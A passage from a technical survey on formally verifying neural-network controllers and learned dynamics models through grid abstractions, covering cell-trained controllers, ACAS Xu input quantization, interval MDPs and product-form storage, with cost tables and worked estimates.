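When the controller sees only the cell, the running time barely depends on the size of the network. Verisig 2.0, by contrast, took 80 times as long on the larger mountain car network as on the smaller one. But the cell-based approach still took 19 to 54 minutes per round on the four-variable tasks, compared with at most a minute and a half on the two-variable ones.

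Only B2 lost reward, about 12%. The cart-pole reward was 500 either way, the most an episode can earn in Gymnasium, so a small loss there would not show. Cell-trained controllers were also less affected by slight measurement noise, because a disturbed state often stays in the same cell and gets the same action.

Jin and colleagues report no cell counts. At the 2021 program's 0.9 milliseconds per cell, their 27 seconds would cover about 30,000 cells, so their mountain car grid was probably much coarser than the 2021 one.

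### A rounding layer inside the network

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, built the rounding into the network as an extra first layer. Its 2n units use a floor function to compute the endpoints of the cell's intervals, and they stay fixed during training. The layer added about 1 to 8 seconds to training runs of up to a minute, and the reward curves stayed close to those of ordinary networks.

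Their checking program keeps the reachable set as a collection of boxes and cuts each box along the cell boundaries. For each piece, it evaluates the network at any one point, then computes a box around the states that the piece can reach, including those between control steps. Unlike a grid-based abstraction, it does not round these new boxes outwards to whole cells. Cutting multiplies the boxes, so the program merges neighbours that nearly line up. In the experiments, the number of boxes stayed small with merging and grew rapidly without it.

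Tian and colleagues tested whether four networks per task reached a goal region while avoiding an unsafe one, and all 28 networks passed. ACC, the cruise control task, has six variables.

| Task | Variables | Cell width | Size of start set | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 0.02 | 25 cells | 43 to 53 s |
| B2 | 2 | 0.1 | 4 cells | 9 to 12 s |
| B3 | 2 | 0.2 | under one cell | 4 s |
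| B4 | 3 | 0.2 | under one cell | 1 to 2 s |
| B5 | 3 | 0.1 | under one cell | 6 to 14 s |
| Tora | 4 | 0.2 | under one cell | 112 to 133 s |
| ACC | 6 | 1 (positions), 0.1 (the rest) | under one cell | 15 to 18 s |

The six-variable cruise control benchmark, ACC, took less time to verify than B1, which has two variables. Its small start set explains much of the difference. Both accelerations start at exactly zero, each speed varies by 0.05 and each position by 1, so the whole set would fit into one cell. With cells 1 unit wide in position and 0.1 wide in speed and acceleration, covering 100 units of each position, 10 of each speed and 4 of each acceleration would take (100 × 100 × 40)², or 160 billion, cells. The proof therefore covers only a tiny part of the state space.

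The effect of network size on verification time is also clearest on ACC. When the network grew from three layers of 20 units to four layers of 100, Verisig 2.0's time rose from 113 to 2,617 seconds, while the time with the rounding layer stayed at 15 seconds, most of it spent computing the physics. Tian and colleagues still expect the number of reachable boxes to explode in the worst case, and they suggest using coarser cells with a linear control law in each.

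In Tian, Zhi and colleagues' *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (2023), the network receives the cell and returns the coefficients of a linear function, and the action is that function of the exact state. This makes the control smoother than a constant action per cell, which jumps at every cell boundary. None of the earlier three studies measured smoothness. In a worked example with the dynamics of B2, the trained coefficients make the action change by about 1.9 per unit of either variable. To follow it, a controller with constant actions on cells 0.1 wide would need jumps of about 0.19, and 1,600 cells to cover the region. The linear version has four cells, and its jumps are at most 0.24. The study also includes a proof for a task with 12 variables, which follows the reachable set forward in time.

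### Collision avoidance by enumeration

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft to turn left or right. Its designers computed a table scoring each action in each situation, and trained networks to reproduce it because the table takes up gigabytes. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed rounding each input to the nearest point in the table before running the network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so a program can try them all.

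Each network takes five inputs. The table has 32 values for the distance to the other aircraft, 41 for its direction, 41 for its heading and 4 for the speed of each aircraft, which makes 860,672 combinations. Evaluating all of them on one processor core took 0.384 seconds for a network with five layers of 50 units and 0.866 seconds for one with seven layers of 100, or at most about a microsecond per input. ReluVal, the tool from the mountain car study, took 0.622 and 171 seconds respectively, on several cores, to check a single property that covers only 60 of the combinations.

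Rounding doesn't reduce accuracy at the table's points because it leaves them unchanged. The two networks chose the same action as the table at 96.9% and 98.5% of these points. Rounding does reduce accuracy between the points, but Jia and Rinard did not measure by how much. They rely on earlier simulations in which looking up the nearest table entry gave effective advice. However, the 41 directions are 9° apart, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5°, which is almost 800 feet sideways at a distance of 10,000 feet.

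The number of combinations depends on which variables the designers leave out. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a version of the system with both speeds held constant, which has 53,792 points for each of its 40 networks. Adding the two speeds with four values each multiplies this by 16, and 20 values each would multiply it by 400.

Jia and Rinard checked only which action the network chooses in a given situation. Whether the aircraft avoid each other depends on the whole loop, which Bak and Tran (2022) analysed with a similar rounding step in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Their program works backwards from collisions. It divides the unsafe states into small sets and computes exactly which states could have led to each set one second earlier. It then evaluates the networks on the rounded states in that region and keeps those where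 the network gives the command that leads to the collision. The collision cannot happen if the program eventually runs out of predecessors, but if it traces back to states where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, it has found a failure.

For the full range of speeds, the program found failures within a minute, and some of them also occurred with the original networks, without rounding. In one of these, the system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path. When the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system was safe. The proof needed 3.7 million starting sets and took about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The proof assumes perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight, and does not carry over to the networks without rounding.

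This system has five continuous variables: two for relative position, one for heading and two for the speeds, which stay constant during an encounter. A grid over the whole region at the same resolution would have about 5 billion cells. The backward search avoids most of them because few states lead to a collision.

Bak and Tran also compared their method with an earlier proof for a simpler system with ordinary networks and fixed speeds. That proof took 227 processor-hours, mostly to analyse the networks on 74 million cells. With the same fixed speeds, their program used 38,400 starting sets and finished in 60.6 seconds on 128 processors. That is up to 2.2 processor-hours, about a hundredth of the earlier total. Part of the saving comes from searching backwards. Their method took up to 200 milliseconds per starting set, compared with 11 milliseconds per cell for the older one, because each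 starting set has a whole tree of predecessors.

Ordinary networks can be bounded in much less computing time. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), bounding all the networks on every cell took 5.54 processor-hours for a vertical version of the system with two continuous variables.

### How much of the ceiling is due to the network

These cases give little sign that removing the network analysis allows proofs for much larger systems, at least with methods that build the finite model, which suggests that the analysis was not the main obstacle. Cart-pole is the largest task with a complete finite model, and the seven-variable platoon stopped at the limit. The improvement was mainly in the time horizon. Bacci and Parker's cart-pole model covered seven steps, while the model for the cell-trained controller covers unlimited time.

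A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A program that becomes s times as fast per cell can handle s times as many cells in the same time, which allows log s / log κ more variables with κ intervals per axis. The 2021 program needed 1 to 2 milliseconds per cell, compared with about 250 for Bacci and Parker's pendulum in 2022. A 200-fold speedup allows 1.8 more variables with 20 intervals per axis and 1.2 more with 100. The 2021 program has no speed advantage over ReluVal, which took 0.2 milliseconds per cell on the mountain car.

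The cell-trained programs were also slow. At Jia and Rinard's rate of a microsecond per evaluation, running the network on 10 million cart-pole cells would take about 10 seconds. The run took 4.1 hours, so nearly all of that time went into computing successors, storing the model and checking it. The experimenters chose the limit of 10 million cells, and better code could probably raise it considerably.

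These comparisons are weak evidence. The tasks differ in physics, step length and how long the property must hold (from a fixed number of steps to forever), and the machines range from one core to 128 virtual processors. Most of the start sets are tiny, so a large state dimension may add little computation. Jin and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same tasks but checked them with two different programs. Their loop also stops only when the proof succeeds, so it delivers only controllers that their program can verify.

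The design can also make the cell count larger than a proof requires. The action is constant on each cell, so the cells have to be fine enough for good control as well as for the proof, whereas an ordinary network needs them to be fine enough only for the proof. Julian and Kochenderfer used 341,523 cells to prove that an ordinary network succeeds from every starting state on the mountain car. The cell-trained controller used a grid of 25 billion cells, and the program visited 1.3 million of them for a start set 0.0001 wide.

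## Reported cases: networks that model the dynamics

In the earlier cases, the equations of motion were known and the network was the controller. Here a network replaces the equations, so the finite model describes that network. A proof therefore holds for the network's predictions, not for the real machine. If the network predicts that a car stops within 30 metres and the real car needs 40, the car can crash even though the proof is correct.

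If the network's prediction is never wrong by more than ε anywhere in the region, one can enlarge every box of next states by ε before listing the successors. The finite model then includes everything the real system can do, so the proof also holds for the real system. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) certifies such an ε for networks that approximate known equations. Without equations, finding ε requires data and an assumption about how much the real system can vary between the recorded points. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) covers networks with random weights. It computes a lower bound on the probability of safely reaching a goal, using a backward pass over a partition of the state space.

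### From a network to an IMDP

As described earlier, Adams and colleagues bound the network on each cell with two linear functions and use the erf formula to get limits on the transition probabilities. At each corner of the cell, the two functions give a small box. The convex hull of these boxes (the smallest convex set containing them) contains every mean next state (the next state before noise). The program then draws one larger box around the hull.

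Suppose the state has one variable x, and on the cell from 0.4 to 0.6 the mean next state lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.1. These bounds are 0.2 and 0.3 at the left end and 0.3 and 0.4 at the right end, so the mean next state lies between 0.2 and 0.4 for the whole cell. With five variables, a cell has 32 corners.

Using the larger box means the program doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem for every pair of cells. Only the points of the box nearest to and farthest from the target matter, and target cells that lie on the same side of the box share them. However, the box also makes the probability intervals wider. Adams and colleagues go back to the hull only for the lower limit when the target overlaps the box.

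After solving the IMDP, the program splits the cells with the highest uncertainty score and repeats. The score is the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success from the cell, multiplied by the total width of the probability intervals on all transitions into it. A cell with bounds of 0.3 and 0.9 and a total width of 5 scores 3, while a cell with bounds of 0.90 and 0.95 and a total width of 20 scores 1. The program halves each chosen cell only along the axis on which the linear functions stretch the cell's edges most. Each split therefore adds one cell for any n, whereas halving a five-variable cell on every axis would add 31.

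### Two, three and five variables

Adams and colleagues ran three cases on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

| Variables | Task | Actions | Hidden layers | Cells | Equivalent cells per axis | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | visit two goals, avoid obstacles | 4 | 3 × 20 | 1,500 | 39 | 65 s |
| 3 | steer a car past an obstacle to a goal | 7 | 4 × 50 | about 10,000 | 22 | 36 min |
| 5 | reach a goal, avoid obstacles | 3 | 5 × 100 | about 15,000 | 7 | about 2 h |

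Building the abstractions took 1.5 of the 2 hours in the five-variable case. For the car, the final model had roughly a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid at the model's finest resolution.

The number of cells grows only tenfold from two variables to five, because the resolution falls from 39 intervals per axis to 7. Keeping 39 would have taken about 87 million cells. The five-variable result is still informative, since Adams and colleagues report that the system either almost always or almost never succeeds for a large part of the region, though they give no percentage.

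The 15,000 cells cover the region more finely than the average suggests because three of its five axes are short. The first two variables run from −2 to 2, but the other three run only from −0.4 to 0.4. If all the cells were cubes, each would be 0.22 wide, with 18 intervals on each long axis and between three and four on each short one. If the three short axes had also run from −2 to 2, the same cell width would have required 125 times as many cells, about 1.9 million, and a flat IMDP of roughly 170 TB.

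The noise probably helps too. Adams and colleagues list it as a covariance of 0.05 on each of the five variables, which would mean a standard deviation of 0.22. A state whose mean lands at the center of the region would then stay within all three short ranges only 80% of the time, so no cell outside the goal could reach the required success probability of 0.95. Since many apparently do, 0.05 is more likely the standard deviation.

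On that reading, a cell 0.22 wide spans about 4.5 standard deviations. Even if the mean next state stays at the cell's centre, the noise pushes the state out with probability at least 0.12 per step. The state therefore cannot stay in one cell forever, which is the possibility that self-loops introduce in noise-free models and that blocks "eventually" proofs there.

The car model, with three variables and seven actions, has 700 million combinations of starting cell, action and target cell, almost the same as the 675 million for the model with five variables and three actions. Dense storage would take about 11 GB for either. Adams and colleagues don't explain why they stopped refining where they did, but memory is a plausible reason on a 16 GB laptop, unless they stored the models sparsely.

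### How much adaptive refinement saves

*Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (2023), a follow-up, uses the same kind of five-variable task with more cells. It feeds a network's output into a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an error estimate with each prediction. The IMDP includes this estimated error, so its probabilities also account for the uncertainty that the data leave. The score is similar but counts the intervals on transitions out of a cell.

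| | Cells | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables, start | 20,482 | 20% | 43% |
| Three variables, after two refinements | 38,885 | 43% | 13% |
| Five variables, start | 21,171 | 17% | 67% |
| Five variables, after two refinements | 42,633 | 44% | 39% |

"Proved" is the share of the region's volume from which the system succeeds with probability at least 0.95. Doubling the number of cells in the right places more than doubled that share in both cases. But with five variables, 39% of the region was still undecided after nearly six hours on a desktop computer.

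In both cases the final model had about a tenth as many cells as a uniform grid at the model's finest level. For five variables, that grid would have about 430,000 cells, or 13 per axis. By the log s / log κ rule from the previous section, a tenfold saving at 13 intervals per axis offsets the growth in cell count from 0.9 of an extra variable. The fivefold saving that Adams and colleagues report for the car offsets the growth from about half a variable.

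Refinement took little time here because the linear bounds for a cell also hold for its pieces, so the program could reuse them. Computing the initial bounds for 21,171 cells and three actions took 260 minutes, or about a quarter of a second per cell for each action. This was about three quarters of the total time.

The error estimate can be wrong. In a two-variable system with four actions, the true dynamics should have fallen within two standard deviations of the prediction about 95% of the time, but for one action they did so only 21% of the time. Adding a layer to the network or changing the training fixed this, though finding the problem required comparing the predictions with the true system.

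### A cart and pendulum

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions*, ten Voorde (2024) applied the method of Adams and colleagues to a cart that balances a pendulum. Ten Voorde used three controllers that keep the pendulum upright: one drives the cart right, one holds it still and one drives it left. For each controller, ten Voorde trained one network to imitate the closed loop with a time step of 0.1 seconds. The equations of motion were known, so ten Voorde could compare the finite model, the networks and the simulated physics.

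The grid had 16 × 16 × 10 × 10 = 25,600 cells, the equivalent of about 13 per axis. Each cell was 0.125 metres wide in position, 0.08 radians in angle, 0.7 metres per second in cart velocity and 0.96 radians per second in angular velocity. Building the model took 76.7 minutes on an eight-core server, and computing the best switching rule took another 12.5. Bounding the networks took 8% of the building time, and computing the probability limits for nearly 2 billion combinations of cell, action and target took the rest. With the deep kernel model, bounding took most of the time, so which step takes longer depends on the software and the learned model as well as on n.

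The task was to reach a target region within 20 steps without leaving the grid. Ten Voorde examined the cells with velocities near zero, and none reached the required probability of 0.95. An earlier test with a single controller, on a smaller region with the same number of cells, also certified none. In simulations with both the network and the physics, however, the controller succeeded from practically every sampled start in many of these cells. The failure to certify these cells therefore came from the abstraction, not the controller or the network.

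ten Voorde traces it to loose network bounds. In a plot for one sample cell, the computed box was much larger than the network's true range in position and angle, though fairly tight in the two velocities.

The cell sizes would have caused trouble even with perfect bounds. Two pendulums at the same angle, but at opposite ends of a cell's angular velocity interval, end up 0.096 radians apart after one step if each keeps its velocity. Adding the cell's own width of 0.08 radians spreads the angle over 2.2 cells. Narrower velocity cells would help, but halving the width on both velocity axes quadruples the number of cells and makes the flat model 16 times as large.

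The noise was also far smaller than the cells. Ten Voorde set it from the networks' prediction errors on test data, and each cell was 36 to 107 standard deviations wide. At that ratio, if the box of next states contains the centre of a bad cell, the state can move there in the model with a probability of practically 1. The lower bound on the probability of success then easily drops to 0.

The useless bounds also produced a bad controller. The switching rule picks the action with the best lower bound, so it gives no guidance where all the lower bounds are near zero. The chosen actions showed no clear pattern, the simulated cart switched erratically between controllers, and it succeeded less than 40% of the time even from the best cells in the slice. The next section compares two storage methods on a neural cart-pole model with 192,000 cells, 7.5 times as many as here.

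### A handwriting model with 28 cells

*A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models* (Yang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) uses sampled data to place the cells. Its networks have 20 hidden units and model, in two variables, how a pen moves when people draw a shape. The program generates 20 random trajectories and repeatedly halves the widest cell, as long as the split divides the sampled points evenly enough and the cells stay above a minimum width. This produced 28 cells for one shape and 27 for another, or about five per axis, with more cells where the pen spends more time.

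A network verification tool then computed which cells each cell can reach. The program also deleted a cell's self-loop if the sampled trajectories never stayed in the cell for more than 100 steps. The deletion is based only on samples, without even the statistical certificate that Peper and colleagues attach to their version.

Yang and colleagues checked three properties, and all three held in the finite model. Only one, that every path from a given cell goes next to cell 25, is the kind that carries over from an over-approximation to the network. Each of the other two requires that some path lead from one cell to another, and such a path may exist only in the model.

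They also give a condition under which a transition holds for the real handwriting. If the network is within ε of the true system, and the box of next states, widened by ε on every side, fits inside a single cell, then the real system makes the same transition. With so few cells, this condition is easiest to meet where the motion contracts strongly.

### Cases with more than five variables

Some later studies name systems with six or more variables. In most of them, the variables in the description outnumber those that vary independently.

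*Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) also partitions the region and bounds the network on each cell, but instead of building a finite model, it looks for one polynomial that is high outside the safe region and low at the start, and whose expected value rises by at most β per step. A small β means a low risk of leaving the safe region. The largest system is an acrobot, a two-link pendulum, described by six numbers: the sine and cosine of two angles, and two angular velocities. The two angles and two velocities determine its state, so n is 4. With 288 cells, the guaranteed probability of staying safe was 0.088. For a five-variable robot with up to 1,728 cells, it was 0. The published figures are consistent with a horizon of a single step. Adding a corrective controller raised both guarantees to about 0.95.

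The bottleneck in that study was the optimisation, because the number of constraints grows with the number of cells. For a four-variable cart-pole model, going from 960 to 3,840 cells raised the guarantee from 0.375 to 0.599 and the computation time from 18 minutes to almost 4 hours.

The most substantial six-variable grid is for an Earth-observing satellite. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) learns a deep kernel model from a spacecraft simulator and computes which of 35 actions are safe in each cell. The variables are battery power, reaction wheel speed, three rotation rates and the pointing error to the sun. The grid has 51,450 cells, or about six per axis, and building the model took 17 hours. The model would need 1.5 TB if stored densely. Sparse storage should be effective, because the simulated disturbance was small and bounded, so most transitions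 should have a probability of exactly zero.

For 59.6% of the cells, the program guaranteed safety over the next two steps, or two minutes. When the requirement was to stay safe forever, it found no safe action in any cell. The study suggests that the six variables leave out too much. The wheel speed, for example, is a single number without a direction, so the next state is uncertain even when all six numbers are known exactly. The study proposes a larger set of variables, but adding even one with six intervals would multiply the number of cells by six. In simulation, the two-step rule kept satellites safe for much longer than the two minutes it guarantees. All 1,000 satellites that chose randomly among the permitted actions survived ten orbits, while all those without the restriction failed.

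Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) avoid the large grid by compressing the state first (*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*). Their largest example has 26 variables: a robot's position in a room and 24 laser distance readings. A neural controller takes the readings and the direction to the goal as input. An encoder network maps the 26 variables to two, and the grid covers only that two-dimensional space.

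Many full states can map to the same point of the plane, so the next point is not unique. Reed and colleagues therefore learn a model that predicts a set of possible next points, and they bound the learning error under a smoothness assumption. They restrict the encoder's architecture so that they can locate obstacles and the goal in the plane from samples, with at least 99.99% confidence. If a cell passes, the guarantee of success covers every full state that maps into it.

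About 48% of the plane passed after roughly two hours. In a fixed room, though, the robot's position determines all 24 readings, so the state dimension in the sense used here is 2. The learned plane looks like a flipped and rescaled floor plan. The method's contribution is that it doesn't need to be told which two numbers matter.

Their six-variable example is likewise a three-variable system with redundant measurements added. Here Reed and colleagues also tried a grid on all six variables, with more cells than the compressed version. After 51 minutes they had proved that the system stays in the region, but they could prove arrival at the goal only for states that were already there. With the compressed version, they proved arrival at the goal for the whole plane. That version used two variables, one fewer than the system's true dimension, which worked because the task was simple and every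 run spirals in to the origin. With an obstacle, the proved share fell to 47%.

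## Experiments that change one factor at a time

The published cases differ in physics, networks, resolution and hardware at once, so it is hard to say what limited any one of them. A few studies keep the system and the grid fixed and change only the kind of finite model or how a program stores it. Others keep the method fixed and change only the grid, the number of samples or the number of state variables.

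### Storing one list per coordinate

Adams and colleagues compute each probability limit in a flat IMDP as a product of n factors, one per coordinate. Mathiesen and colleagues store the factors without multiplying them, which gives the product form.

Take a grid of 100 position intervals and 100 velocity intervals. For one starting cell and one action, the flat model needs limits for 10,000 target cells. The product form needs limits for 100 position intervals and 100 velocity intervals, or 200 in all. With n variables, the whole model takes

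2n · κⁿ⁺¹ · |A| numbers instead of 2 · κ²ⁿ · |A|.

Storage falls by a factor of κⁿ⁻¹/n. For κ = 20 and one action, a four-variable model shrinks from 410 GB to 205 MB, and a six-variable model from 66,000 TB to 123 GB. The number of cells stays at κⁿ.

Multiplying the factors is correct only if the noise in each coordinate is independent of the noise in the others. The noise-free part of the motion can still link the coordinates in any way. Suppose a gust pushes a vehicle either forwards and to the right or backwards and to the left, each with probability ½. "Forwards" and "right" each have probability ½, so the product form gives "forwards and right" a probability of ¼, but the true probability is ½. Nazeri and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities don't factor over the grid, no product-form model contains them, however wide its intervals.

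There are two partial remedies. A change of coordinates can sometimes make the noise independent, but the obstacles may then lie at an angle to the grid. Mathiesen and colleagues also allow the noise to be a mixture of several Gaussians and store one product-form model for each, so the gust would need two models.

The assumption of independent noise is restrictive for systems like cart-pole. A random force on the cart changes the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity together, whereas the neural cart-pole benchmark below adds independent noise to all four state variables.

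### Tighter bounds on the same grid

The product form also gives tighter guarantees, because it allows fewer joint distributions. Suppose that in each of two coordinates the state lands on the left with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and that a run fails if the state lands on the same side in both. The flat model gives each of the four combinations the interval [0.16, 0.36]. Its worst case assigns 0.36 and 0.32 to the two failing combinations and 0.16 to each of the others, for a failure probability of 0.68. The product form keeps the two coordinates separate, so the failure probability is at most 0.52, which occurs when both probabilities are 0.6 or both are 0.4.

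This exact worst case is hard to find in general, so Mathiesen and colleagues treat one coordinate at a time. For each outcome in the first coordinate, their program picks the worst probability for the second. In the example, it picks 0.6 for "left" if the first coordinate landed on the left and 0.4 if it landed on the right, which gives a failure probability of 0.6. They prove that the resulting bound is always valid and never looser than the flat model's.

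The table gives the average guaranteed probability of success over ten steps, with the same grid for both models.

| System | n | Cells | Flat | Product form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, reach a goal and avoid an obstacle | 2 | 1,600 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Car parking | 2 | 1,600 | 0.213 | 0.269 |
| Car with learned dynamics | 3 | 25,600 | 0.216 | 0.362 |
| Heating of a building | 4 | 1,225 | 0.090 | 0.263 |

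For the car with learned dynamics, the three-variable deep kernel model described earlier, memory fell from 14.3 GB to 0.35 GB and building time from 337 to 14 seconds. But the product form can't use adaptive refinement, which had cut the number of cells to between a fifth and a tenth in earlier studies. All cells share the same list of intervals on each axis, so splitting one cell also splits every other cell that shares the divided interval.

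### A neural cart-pole model and a seven-variable linear system

The cart-pole benchmark uses a network with two hidden layers of 256 units to predict the next state. The program chooses between pushing left and pushing right, and the task is to stay inside the region for ten steps. The linear systems have no network and no choice of action. All runs used 12 processor cores.

| System | Model | Cells per axis | Build | Solve | Memory | Mean guaranteed probability | Mean gap between bounds |
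|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, n = 4 | flat | 21 | 42,326 s | 3.75 s | 1.6 GB | 0.000 | 0.72 |
| Cart-pole, n = 4 | product | 21 | 236 s | 551 s | 0.61 GB | 0.004 | 0.76 |
| Linear, n = 6 | product | 8 | 9 s | 360 s | 0.24 GB | 0.958 | 0.04 |
| Linear, n = 7 | product | 8 | 66 s | 13,904 s | 2.3 GB | 0.952 | 0.05 |

For cart-pole, the product form cut the building time by a factor of 180 but took almost 150 times as long to solve, and the total time fell by a factor of 54. Solving took longer because the product-form algorithm works through every target cell, while the flat model was stored sparsely and the solver read only its nonzero entries. Sparse storage also explains why memory fell by a factor of only 2.6. For the linear systems, flat storage would have taken an estimated 1.1 TB and 70.4 TB.

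The cart-pole guarantee is almost useless, because the lower bounds average 0.004 and the upper bounds about 0.77. But at least one cell has a lower bound of 0.41 or more, since the largest improvement over the flat model is 0.41.

The choice of region explains much of this. Both velocities run from −34 to 34, so with 20 intervals each velocity cell is 3.4 wide. As in ten Voorde's cart model, such wide velocity cells widen the range of possible angles. If the network's time step is Gymnasium's 0.02 seconds, one step adds 0.068 radians to that range, about twice the width of an angle cell. Under Gymnasium's equations, one push changes the angular velocity by only about 0.3 radians per second, less than a tenth of a velocity cell's width, so the finite model captures little of the controller's effect.

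The upper bounds are loose too. In Gymnasium's physics, a pole turning faster than 10 radians per second almost always leaves the allowed range within ten steps, whatever the controller does. Such speeds make up 70% of the region, so if the network imitates this physics, the true average can't be much above 0.3. Limiting both velocities to ±3.4 would make the velocity cells ten times narrower without adding cells. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about four-variable problems in general.

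The linear systems are easy in comparison. Each variable's next value is 0.7 times its present value minus 0.1 times its neighbour's, plus noise, and the task is to keep every variable between −1 and 1. From any state in this range, each variable's next value before noise is within 0.8 of zero, so it is at least 0.2 from the nearest edge. The noise is listed with a variance of 0.1, but guarantees above 0.95 would then be impossible for six variables, so 0.1 is probably the standard deviation. The nearest edge is then at least two standard deviations away, and each variable has at most a 2.3% chance of leaving the range at each step. Even a model with a single cell would therefore guarantee a probability of 0.20 that the seven-variable system stays in range. Using eight intervals per axis raises this to 0.95.

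A seven-variable system on a coarse grid can have a strong guarantee while a four-variable system on a finer grid has almost none. The two systems differ in physics, region and whether they include a network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of these. It does show that a proof can be informative even for large n when the dynamics pull states together.

### The price of a finer grid

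The car parking task isolates the effect of the grid. Each of its two coordinates follows x' = 0.9x + 0.7u plus noise, and there are nine actions. In the measurements by Mathiesen and colleagues given earlier, going from 50 to 600 intervals per axis cut the gap between the bounds from 0.0204 to 0.0014 but raised memory use from 36 MB to 59 GB.

With more variables, the same refinement costs far more. The table applies the product-form formula to a single action.

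| n | Cells, 50 per axis | Cells, 600 per axis | Memory, 50 per axis | Memory, 600 per axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 360,000 | 4 MB | 6.9 GB |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 130 billion | 20 GB | 5,000 TB |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 47 million billion | 75 TB | 2.7 billion TB |

The refinement multiplies the number of cells by 144 for two variables, by about 21,000 for four and by 3 million for six. Most proofs don't need a gap as small as 0.0014, but smaller improvements also take much more memory and time. For the neural cart-pole model, doubling the intervals per axis to halve the gap would raise the memory from 0.6 GB to 20 GB and the solving time from 9 minutes to about 39 hours. A second doubling would take 630 GB and more than a year. These estimates assume that the gap keeps shrinking as 1/κ. It did so in a two-variable system that contracts by a tenth per step, but an unstable system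 such as cart-pole may need more intervals.

The type of finite model also affects how many cells are needed to reach a given accuracy. Mathiesen and colleagues ran the same task with SySCoRe, a tool that stores single probabilities and accounts for the rounding error separately. SySCoRe reached a gap of 0.0060 with 360,000 cells and 115 MB, while the product form reached 0.0070 with 22,500 cells but used 938 MB.

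So for about the same accuracy, SySCoRe needs four times as many intervals per axis, and the product form needs more memory per cell. If SySCoRe's memory per cell and the number of actions stay constant, the two would already need more than 40 TB each with four variables. With six, the product form would need about a tenth as much memory as SySCoRe.

### Estimating the probabilities from samples

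Nazeri and colleagues compared flat and product-form models in a setting where the equations are unknown. Their program receives a limit on how fast the dynamics can change with the state, along with recorded transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. It draws a box around each recorded next state, large enough to hold the next states of the whole cell under the same noise. For each interval on each axis, it counts how many boxes lie inside the interval and how many touch it, and turns the counts into lower and upper limits on the probability that the next state lands there. All the limits hold at once with 95% confidence.

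This study uses no neural network. The program designs its own controller, a table with an action for every cell, so the results don't include the computation or looseness of bounding a network. Each task is to reach a goal region, and the results table gives the guaranteed probability of doing so from one starting state, with 25,000 samples for each pair of cell and action.

| System | n | Cells | Flat memory | Product memory | Flat guarantee | Product guarantee |
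|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 40,000 | 162 MB | 35 MB | 0.893 | 0.908 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 250,000 | 369 MB | 140 MB | 0.888 | 0.902 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 125,000 | 6.2 GB | 0.40 GB | 0.861 | 0.922 |
| Planar robot | 4 | 810,000 | 80 GB | 3.4 GB | out of memory | 0.868 |

The memory savings range from 2.6-fold to 24-fold, whereas the formula for dense storage predicts 100-fold for the pendulum and 6,750-fold for the robot. The measured savings are smaller because both programs store their models sparsely, which already removes most of what the product form would otherwise save. The saving still grows with n, and without it the robot model would not have fitted into the computer's 18 GB.

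The robot's four-variable model can be split into two two-variable models, one per axis. Position and velocity along one axis never affect those along the other, and the noise and the actions are separate too. One could solve the two models with 900 cells each and multiply their probabilities of being in the goal at a given step. This would not work for cart-pole, where the motions of the cart and the pole are coupled.

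Reducing the samples per pair from 25,000 to 1,000 on the same grid lowered the product-form guarantee for the unicycle from 0.92 to 0.27 and the flat guarantee from 0.861 to 0.0009. Most of the looseness at 1,000 samples therefore came from the shortage of data. The product form uses the same data more efficiently because it has fewer probabilities to estimate, so each one can use a larger share of the 5% allowance for error. By the formula in the study, the product form for the unicycle would need about a quarter fewer samples per pair than the flat form to estimate each limit equally well.

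The total number of samples is proportional to the number of cells. For the robot, 810,000 cells with nine actions each and 25,000 samples per action make 182 billion transitions. At the robot's rate of one step per second, recording them on a single real machine would take about 5,800 years, so in practice the method needs a simulator.

Some properties cannot be verified at any grid resolution. A finite sample cannot rule out a transition, so the upper bound on every transition's probability is above zero. Over an unlimited horizon, the worst case therefore eventually leaves the safe region. Nazeri and colleagues prove that the lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever is then 0 for every controller and any amount of data. A known limit on the size of the noise can remove the problem.

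### Sharper probability models

An IMDP also loses information because it treats the intervals for different target cells as separate. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) compares four kinds of model on identical grids. All four are built by dividing the noise range into pieces of known probability and computing, for each cell and each piece, which cells the next state can fall in.

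Suppose there are six cells in a row and five noise pieces, each with probability 0.2. Piece 1 leads to cell 1 or 2, piece 2 to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to piece 5, which leads to cell 5 or 6. The IMDP stores only a probability interval for each cell, which is [0, 0.2] for the two end cells and [0, 0.4] for the others. These intervals allow all the probability to fall on cells 1 to 3, so if the goal is cells 4 to 6, the lower bound is 0. But pieces 4 and 5 always lead to the goal, so the true probability of reaching it is at least 0.4.

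The set-valued model keeps track of which cells each piece can lead to. It takes the worst of these cells for each piece and weights the results by the pieces' probabilities, which gives 0.4 in the example. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the model is never looser than an IMDP built from the same pieces. It also doesn't require independent noise.

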